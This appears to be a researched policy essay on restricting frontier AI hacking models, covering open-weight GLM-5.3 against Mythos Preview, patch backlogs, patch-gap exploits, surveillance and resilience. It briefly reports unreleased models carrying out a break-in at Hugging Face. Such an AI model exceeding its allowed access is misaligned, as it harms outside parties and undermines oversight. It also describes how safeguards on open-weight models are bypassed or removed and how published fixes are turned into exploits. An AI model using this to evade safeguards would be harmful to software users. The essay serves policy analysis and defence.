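| Attack tasks finished in two hours | Z.ai | 105 | 181 (Mythos 5) |
| Attack tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

If Mythos Preview also made 410 attempts, the success rates in Anthropic's test were 12% and 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the April model at building exploits but was well behind the June model.

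GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than Anthropic's. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Attackers would presumably choose different techniques for Claude, so its result is less impressive than it sounds. The exact figure for GLM-5.3 hardly matters, because anyone who runs the model privately can keep trying or remove the safeguards.

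### How many months the restriction gained

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3 around 28 August, about 4.7 months later, including a two-week delay by Z.ai. Anthropic's partners had a slightly longer head start, because many had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai is only one company, but its model, the first comparable one with open weights, was due less than three months after that forecast.

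Z.ai took 4.7 months to match the abilities of Mythos Preview, but it might have needed that long even if everyone had been able to use the model from the start. The closest comparison is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold openly from February. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched its hacking ability in June, about four months later. The similar lag suggests that restricting Mythos Preview slowed Z.ai by a few weeks at most. However, this comparison uses only one pair of models on each side, with different tests.

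Z.ai's methods are consistent with this, since GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more post-training. Some researchers suspect that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. If they are right, withholding a company's best model did little good while the company sold its second-best model to the public.

The restriction could still have been useful without slowing Z.ai. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, criminals would have had the model immediately instead of waiting until August. Compared with publication, the restriction therefore gained up to 4.7 months. The gain is smaller compared with an ordinary release through a monitored service with refusals, because many criminals would have failed to get past the monitoring and refusals. From June, people could also try to jailbreak Fable 5. Axios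 noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

Anthropic is also Z.ai's competitor. It gains if customers think that open-weight models are dangerous and that its own safeguards work, and it chose the tests in its study. But organizations with less at stake support its main finding. CAISI agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in its own assessment, published on 17 September, according to Le Fil IA. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

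Other tests suggest a larger gap between the two companies' models. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also suggests a larger gap. So a lag of 4.7 months is probably about right for building exploits, but too short for complete attacks on a network.

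### Testing a model at its worst before publishing it

A developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, so it needs to know beforehand what people could do with the model after altering it. Testing the unaltered model doesn't show this, because the model may refuse to do things it is able to do.

OpenAI tried a better method before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, they let the model browse the web and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that require breaking into a system.

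Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The method shows only what one team could get out of the model with the techniques of the time, while outsiders can keep working on the weights for years and combine them with better tools. A company that wants to publish the weights also has a reason not to try too hard, so it would be better if outside testers did at least part of the work.

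Developers also take a risk if they compare a new model only with other open models. Suppose each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the danger is 2.6 times what it was. Comparing each model with a fixed level of risk prevents this, as long as developers don't raise the level whenever a model reaches it.

GLM-5.3 would probably have done badly in the second comparison even without malicious fine-tuning. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, the previous best open model on that test, scored 32%.

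## Whether defenders can use the time that restriction buys

Defenders had about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the day anyone could download a model roughly as good at building exploits. How much those months helped depends on the fourth premise, that society can cope with whatever gets past the restrictions.

Toner accepts most of the case for strict nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new germ, that some people will try, and that nobody can yet reliably stop them. She disagrees only with the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent the spread of models that can help with such attacks. A new capability is expensive at first but soon becomes cheap, so she wants governments to use the early period to prepare for when many people can afford it.

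Most of the preparations Toner suggests do not require AI. Governments could train the companies that run critical infrastructure, plan the recovery from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and watch more closely for outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch.

Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the stage at which they interrupt the harm. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use more difficult or costly, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. For example, terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance would include agreements between countries on bringing attackers to justice. Defence would include sharing information about attacks and using AI to detect them, and remedy would include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

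Remedies also work against attacks nobody foresaw, and some can be put in place quickly. A hospital can rehearse working with paper records within weeks, but may need years to replace its old machines. Remedies help less in a disease outbreak than in a blackout, because they can't undo deaths.

### When both sides search harder

Defenders also get better tools as AI improves. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence in ground invasions and cyberattacks changes as both sides invest more. In their models, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

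A simple example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *s*, independently of each other. Defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find. The number that attackers have found and defenders have not fixed is then, on average,

100 × *s* × (1 − *f* × *s*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix an eighth |
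|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls as both find more. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better search tools always help attackers more. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who fix them quickly but makes little difference to those who don't. So the number of flaws that defenders fix matters at least as much as the number they find.

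### Finding flaws and fixing them

By Anthropic's count, Project Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Outsiders can't check how many of these the partners fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often repair their own products without announcing it. Anthropic does publish figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. The table combines a May snapshot from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with the November figures from Anthropic (2026):

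| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The situation is probably somewhat better than this suggests, since many of the reports are recent and some are mistaken. However, people may not install a patch after it is released.

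A longer queue of possible flaws is waiting to be checked before they are reported. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. The six outside security firms that check them had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic says this human checking is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes regular free scans for projects that sign up, but more scanning does not add people to write the fixes.

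VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger number is the better measure here. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject.

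Its argument about the burden on maintainers is more convincing. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Since late October, they have required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made publicly, because so many were arriving from all sources. Each mistaken report takes up time that a volunteer could have spent on a serious flaw.

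Carefully checking findings before reporting them seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small scanning service, which checks every finding before reporting it, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and Cornelißen is describing his own work, but 80% is so far above 12% that the checking probably explains some of the difference.

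VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but we would also expect a low number if defenders fixed the most useful flaws first.

The same ledger suggests that a secret flaw doesn't stay secret for long. VulnCheck counted two duplicates, or flaws that somebody else had also reported, in September and more than 1,600 in November. Record-keeping probably explains some of that jump. Still, if other defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can find them too. A Lawfare column doubted that holding back Mythos or GPT-5.5 for 90 days would achieve much, and suggested that the government find out whether vendors were patching.

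### A fix can show attackers the flaw

Even when maintainers write a fix promptly, publishing it can temporarily put users at greater risk. Anyone can compare the old and new code of an open-source program and see what was wrong. Until users receive the update, an attacker can use that flaw against them. Security researchers call this interval the *patch gap*. Few attackers used to be able to exploit it, because doing so took considerable skill and time.

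Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on the Firefox browser. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening a web page in Firefox was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer, including saved passwords.

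The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total, partly to build a realistic offline copy of the target. A first-time attacker might also have to spend a good part of that, but only once. No provider's safeguards stopped the experiment, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The published fixes alone were also not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. The browser has several layers of protection, so the attacks combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had disclosed. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October. This should make similar attacks harder.

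The team also spent around $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome, but it failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that is probably stronger than the one they used, came out soon afterwards.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is much faster than most software. But if a fix is public for seven days before it reaches users, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an attack has five days left to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. Keeping the source code secret protects software less than it used to, because AI is getting better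 at working out what changed from the finished program alone. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows.

The experiment shows how quickly an attacker can use a published fix, but it can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Ament and colleagues make no claim about that. The same model can also help Mozilla find the flaws first, and an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

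### The disclosures of October 2026

In the third week of October, so many serious software flaws came to light that people began to call it "Black October". The worst known was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the pair scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and let attackers run their own code on a server. News of the flaws leaked before fixes were ready, so the developers had to schedule emergency ones. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists several other cases from the same days, including one in which somebody accidentally posted Linux flaws to the wrong group chat.

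The best overview of the actual damage is rather thin. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a technology newsletter, reports these incidents:

- The hosting company Zeabur is closing after attackers compromised 321,810 accounts.
- Quest Diagnostics, a large American medical testing company, reported an exposure of patient data.
- Somebody published a version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, that contained a password stealer.
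- Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. The group had used a freely available AI hacking tool against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems, and in some cases gained high-level access in under three hours.

The summary also describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and developing code, that dated from 2014 and had the maximum severity score. Defenders would have wanted to know about it in any case. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm, because disclosing and fixing a flaw causes trouble briefly but leaves the software safer afterward.

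The harms on that list are serious for the people affected, but they include no blackouts or deaths. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the damage depended on AI, let alone on open-weight models. Weak security was sometimes enough to make the damage possible. The Indian company eMudhra, which issued certificates that let browsers verify websites, had used keys so simple that one was the number 4. A researcher said Claude broke them with a single request.

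### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

A few weeks before these disclosures, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the warnings about Mythos were overblown. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open-weight model at Mythos's level, had been available for over a month and he saw little public sign that much had changed.

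Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who had made a related argument about a closed model. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. But OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-5.5, so its release is weak evidence of what would have happened with open weights.

Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted chaos. Lambert thought Mowshowitz's prediction was more reasonable. He still largely stood by his own argument, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to need an expensive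 and difficult change in how it handles software. He had seen technology companies having to work much harder, but had not seen public infrastructure go down.

Lambert's argument is weakest in its comparison of April and August. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic's partners had spent almost five months using a similar model to look for software flaws. If little happened in September, the flaws might have been less dangerous than people feared, as Lambert argues, or the partners might already have fixed the worst ones. The low share of flaws patched in open-source software supports Lambert's explanation. The partners' unannounced fixes support the other, but outsiders can't count them. One month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in much later.

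Saxe, who had called open-weight models the real emergency before Lambert made his claim, worries about harms that Lambert's test could miss. Criminals could use such models to find unknown flaws in private, and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. The scams would ruin many people without interrupting any public service. Even so, Saxe wants the debate to move beyond whether governments should try harder to deny attackers the best models.

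Security officials seem to have reached a similar view. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think such capabilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

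### What six months is worth

Going by Barry's estimate of the lag in hacking, six months is a realistic head start. Suppose that a capability creates a 1% chance of disaster in each month that people can misuse it and the defence is not yet in place. Defenders begin work on the day the capability first appears in a closed model. The table compares the chance of a disaster if everyone gets the capability at once with the chance if others get it six months later:

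| Time the defence takes | No head start | Six-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 5.9% | 0% |
| 1 year | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| 5 years | 45.3% | 41.9% |

A six-month head start helps defenders most when their defence takes about six months to prepare. If it takes one month, the other five add nothing, and if it takes five years, most of the danger remains.

Browsers are near the top of the table because one company can write the fix, and hundreds of millions of copies install it within days or weeks. Six months is plenty of time to fix a known list of flaws, as long as somebody has the staff. Open-source software maintained by volunteers could also be near the top, but it is currently patched too slowly. Paying people to check reports and write fixes would therefore probably help defenders more than another month of restriction.

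Old industrial systems are among the least able to use the time. Power stations and waterworks often keep their control equipment for 15 or 20 years, and may be able to update it only when they shut down for maintenance. If owners replace such equipment only when it wears out after 20 years, they will replace 2.5% of it in six months. Owners can take some steps sooner, such as disconnecting machines that don't need to be online. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes software that learns the normal readings of a power grid and raises an alarm at unusual ones. He adds that small utilities will need tested tools, instructions and public support to adopt it, which are hard to arrange in six months.

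Most biological defences take even longer to put in place. Britain approved the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, whereas developing a vaccine normally takes many years. It took another year for about half of the world's people to complete a first course. Developers also can't tell which germ to prepare for just from knowing that an AI model can help to make germs. Air filtration works against many different germs, but installing it building by building would take years. Masks are an exception, because existing factories can fill a stockpile within months. DNA suppliers could also install better screening software within six months, if the law already required them to screen.

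Slow defences therefore have to begin before the capability exists. Toner thinks the time to prepare for novices recreating known germs had already started when OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help them. A five-year programme can also continue through ten successive six-month head starts, so the work isn't wasted if the first one runs out.

Toner does not claim that this will be enough. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises. She also points out that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Z.ai's extra post-training improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability in this way, and if outsiders learned to do the same with published weights, defenders might have no head start.

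## What it costs to leave control with a few

If defenders can't get ready in six months, governments may be tempted to tighten the restrictions and keep them longer. That would increase the burden of control, most of which falls on people who would never attack anyone. The fifth premise is that this burden is smaller than the harm control prevents.

### More and more people to watch

Nuclear non-proliferation has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments had to build that system only once, but they would have to keep extending controls on AI. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that started by watching a few laboratories would later have to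 watch the companies that host models, and eventually everyone with a good graphics card. Toner expects such a system to become both more invasive and less effective.

Bostrom argues that if anyone could destroy a city with ordinary materials, states would need to see what everybody was doing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output, and thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

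Every country would have to take part in the system. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even to uphold a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. In some scenarios the system would have to exist before anyone invented the dangerous technology, so people would give up their privacy without knowing whether the danger was real.

Bostrom's imagined surveillance system blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces and names unless an investigation needs them, and uses both software and human supervisors to watch the officers for abuse. These safeguards would help against a nosy officer, but not against a government that controlled the supervisors too. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He does not judge whether it would be worth having overall.

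False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other people each year. Officers would question eight million innocent people a year, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept jailing 100 innocent people for each plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000 each year.

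Nielsen thinks we should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime, given the history of the Stasi and the KGB, and suspects there are other solutions. But he takes the idea seriously. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German, and he is surprised by how little harm technology companies and the NSA seem to have done with such information. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and preserve other freedoms. Nobody has such a design yet, but most existing systems have little outside oversight or competition, so he sees a lot of room for improvement.

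Few advocates of controls on AI want anything like freedom tags, although Toner says that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution. Kapoor and Narayanan have little objection to a government only requiring tests before a model's release, and they consider export controls on chips modest too. They worry about what happens when such measures gain only a few months and officials want more. They ask advocates to say in advance whether they would also ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or stop AI researchers from moving abroad.

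Their own examples suggest that governments don't always go further. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption. But FBI surveillance, which grew after terrorists began using dynamite, continues.

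### Gatekeepers and governments

A gatekeeper can abuse a technology that only it has, or a government can force the gatekeeper to serve purposes it objects to. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised both worries.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

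On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

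The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that unpredictable models and a lack of trust in the company were enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block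 US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expects that the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Some people will be alarmed that a private company could tell an elected government how to use its army, and others that a government could try to ruin a company for refusing. Supporters of open-weight models can point out that the government had a single company to pressure. But open weights would not have helped here, because the department could have used an open-weight model for surveillance or autonomous weapons without asking anyone. A company that controls access can at least refuse and force a public debate.

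But that protection was weak. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. Hegseth also said the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have mattered more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to compel it. Having fewer gatekeepers therefore doesn't clearly make it easier or harder for a government to get its way. Whether independent courts can review its actions, and how quickly, probably matters more. Anthropic had been on the blacklist for six months by the time of the California ruling.

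### Models that never leave the laboratory

Gatekeepers would have even more power if they stopped selling their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to train new ones at all.

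If AI companies kept their most capable models to themselves, a few thousand employees would have research abilities that no university or government had. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. The companies could use such models to build even better ones, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how far ahead they were. Nielsen worries more generally that technical solutions to technical dangers transfer power to the people who build technology.

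Still, if nobody knows how to make a model safe, selling it to everyone would be worse. Some of Mills's sources suggest a compromise in which companies would offer products for science, mathematics and business without giving customers the full model. That would share many of the benefits, but the companies would still decide who got them.

Keeping a model internal also doesn't protect the public from accidents. Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which was not a customer for them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". So if companies keep their best models internal, outside inspectors need access to those models at least as much as to the ones on sale. California's reporting rules for internal models are a small step towards this.

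### What everyone else goes without

About 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026, at most one in a thousand of the organisations and individuals that Anthropic expected to need such tools eventually. Kapoor and Narayanan are most concerned about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which already have weak defences. Supporters of open models make a similar case for volunteer programmers and independent researchers.

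Poorer countries are also likely to be among the last to get access. The organisations that Anthropic added in June came from fewer than a tenth of the world's countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology, but no comparable bargain exists for AI. Countries also have more to lose by going without AI than by going without nuclear power. Horowitz and Kahn note in AI Frontiers that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every part of the economy. A country can use gas or dams instead of nuclear power, but it may have no similar substitute for good AI models.

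These losses are smaller than they look if the restriction is narrow and short. A school in Kenya that uses Windows or Firefox benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, even if nobody there has heard of Mythos. A hospital with no security staff would struggle to use a powerful open-weight model to defend itself. Most people don't need a model's hacking skills, so they lose little from a filter that blocks only those. But indefinite restrictions on publishing any strong model would also take away its other uses, including work in languages and on problems that American companies have little reason to care about.

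### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put most of their effort into *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their earlier paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warned that drastic interventions could make things much worse. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars of damage, people paid researchers to report flaws, tested programs automatically, and improved browsers and the way companies install updates, rather than restricting access to computers.

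Kapoor and Narayanan also point to *fuzzers*, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. But a fuzzer usually just finds an input that makes a program crash, and a skilled person still had to work out how to turn the crash into an attack. GLM-5.3 can do that part too, so attackers gain more from it than they did from fuzzers.

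Others think AI will move too fast for this approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. That objection mainly concerns Kapoor and Narayanan's economic forecasts. Their argument about misuse does not depend on slow adoption, and they say an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a new tool. But if AI improves very quickly, hospitals and power companies, which are among the slowest to change, will have less time to prepare.

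Resilience is also harder to put into practice, because it needs many agencies, companies and local governments to do their jobs well for years, while an official can restrict a company with one letter. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at building resilience and that this makes restriction tempting, but they would rather fix the government. If that fails, a country that gives up restrictions in favour of resilience could end up with neither. The slow patching of open-source software is a reason to worry about this. Restriction and resilience can work together, as they do in Toner's proposal.

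### When the barrier breaks

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails, and people who relied on it have no other defense. The damage is greater than if they had expected it to fail from the start.

Suppose a single barrier stops 99% of attacks. Three separate defences that each stop 80% do about as well, because only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If the single barrier fails, every attack gets through, but if one of the three defences fails, the other two still stop 96%. This assumes that the three don't share a weakness. A bank, its software supplier and its insurer might each have planned on the assumption that only a few governments could find certain flaws. One published model that can find them could then defeat all three defences.

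Control can also weaken defences directly. For example, American export rules left behind weak encryption keys in websites and browsers. A government that keeps a software flaw secret for its own spies also weakens defences, because nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about.

But people can maintain their defences even when a control exists. Central banks got copiers to reject banknotes and also kept making the notes harder to forge, so it mattered less when the copier control failed. Controls can also last, as the nuclear barrier has kept terrorists from getting a bomb for 80 years. For AI, there will often be some warning before a control fails, because open-weight models improve in steps and testers can see roughly how far they are behind the leading models. A well-informed hospital would therefore have time to prepare. The objection is strongest against using control as a substitute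 for other defences. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who would rather not depend on restricting access, say it might help in the short run.

### Who carries the burden

These costs depend heavily on whom a control applies to:

| Who has to comply | Example | What they have to do | What happens as AI gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | Tests before release | Share plans and results, sometimes wait | Covers the newest models but misses older capabilities |
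| Suppliers at a physical step | Checks on DNA orders | Check customers and refuse some orders | Still works while attackers need the supplier |
| Every user | Limits on what people may download or run | Let someone check what is on their computers | Has to cover more and more people |

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a government measure is by whether it acts before there is clear evidence of harm, whether it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. A requirement to test frontier models does badly on the first two criteria, because it acts early and restricts developers, who are not the attackers. But a legislature can pass it in the ordinary way, as California's did. It also applies to a handful of rich companies that chose to build the product and can afford to challenge a bad rule in court. Their number stays small because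 reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive.

Checks at a physical step affect more people, but only when those people do something specific. Somebody who orders harmless DNA may have to prove who they are and wait a little longer. The supplier learns what they ordered, but not what they read, write or believe. This is probably why people who otherwise disagree all support such checks. Toner favours DNA screening among other measures, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesiser. He also suggests licensing hobbyist biologists, which would be a heavier burden than screening but would fall on far fewer people than worldwide surveillance.

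Unlike rules for a few developers, controls on every user restrict people who pose no danger. If one user in a million is dangerous, they restrict 999,999 others to hinder that one. To enforce them, officials would need to know what people keep on their own computers, and a later government could use that information against journalists or opponents. Horowitz and Kahn point out that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but governments don't control degrees the way they control weapons. A rule for a few developers is also easier to repeal if it turns out to be a mistake. The companies stop sending reports, whereas a government that has built a system for watching everybody may not want to give it up.

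The first kind of control makes gatekeepers more powerful, so it needs outside inspectors and courts that can act quickly. The second is not available for every danger. A would-be poisoner needs chemicals and a bioterrorist needs living germs, but a hacker with a downloaded model needs only a computer, or a few hours on a rented one. Companies that rent out computers can check some of their customers, but they can't check someone who owns a suitable machine. The only remaining option is to control every user, which would restrict liberty far more than paying people to fix the flaws that researchers have already reported.
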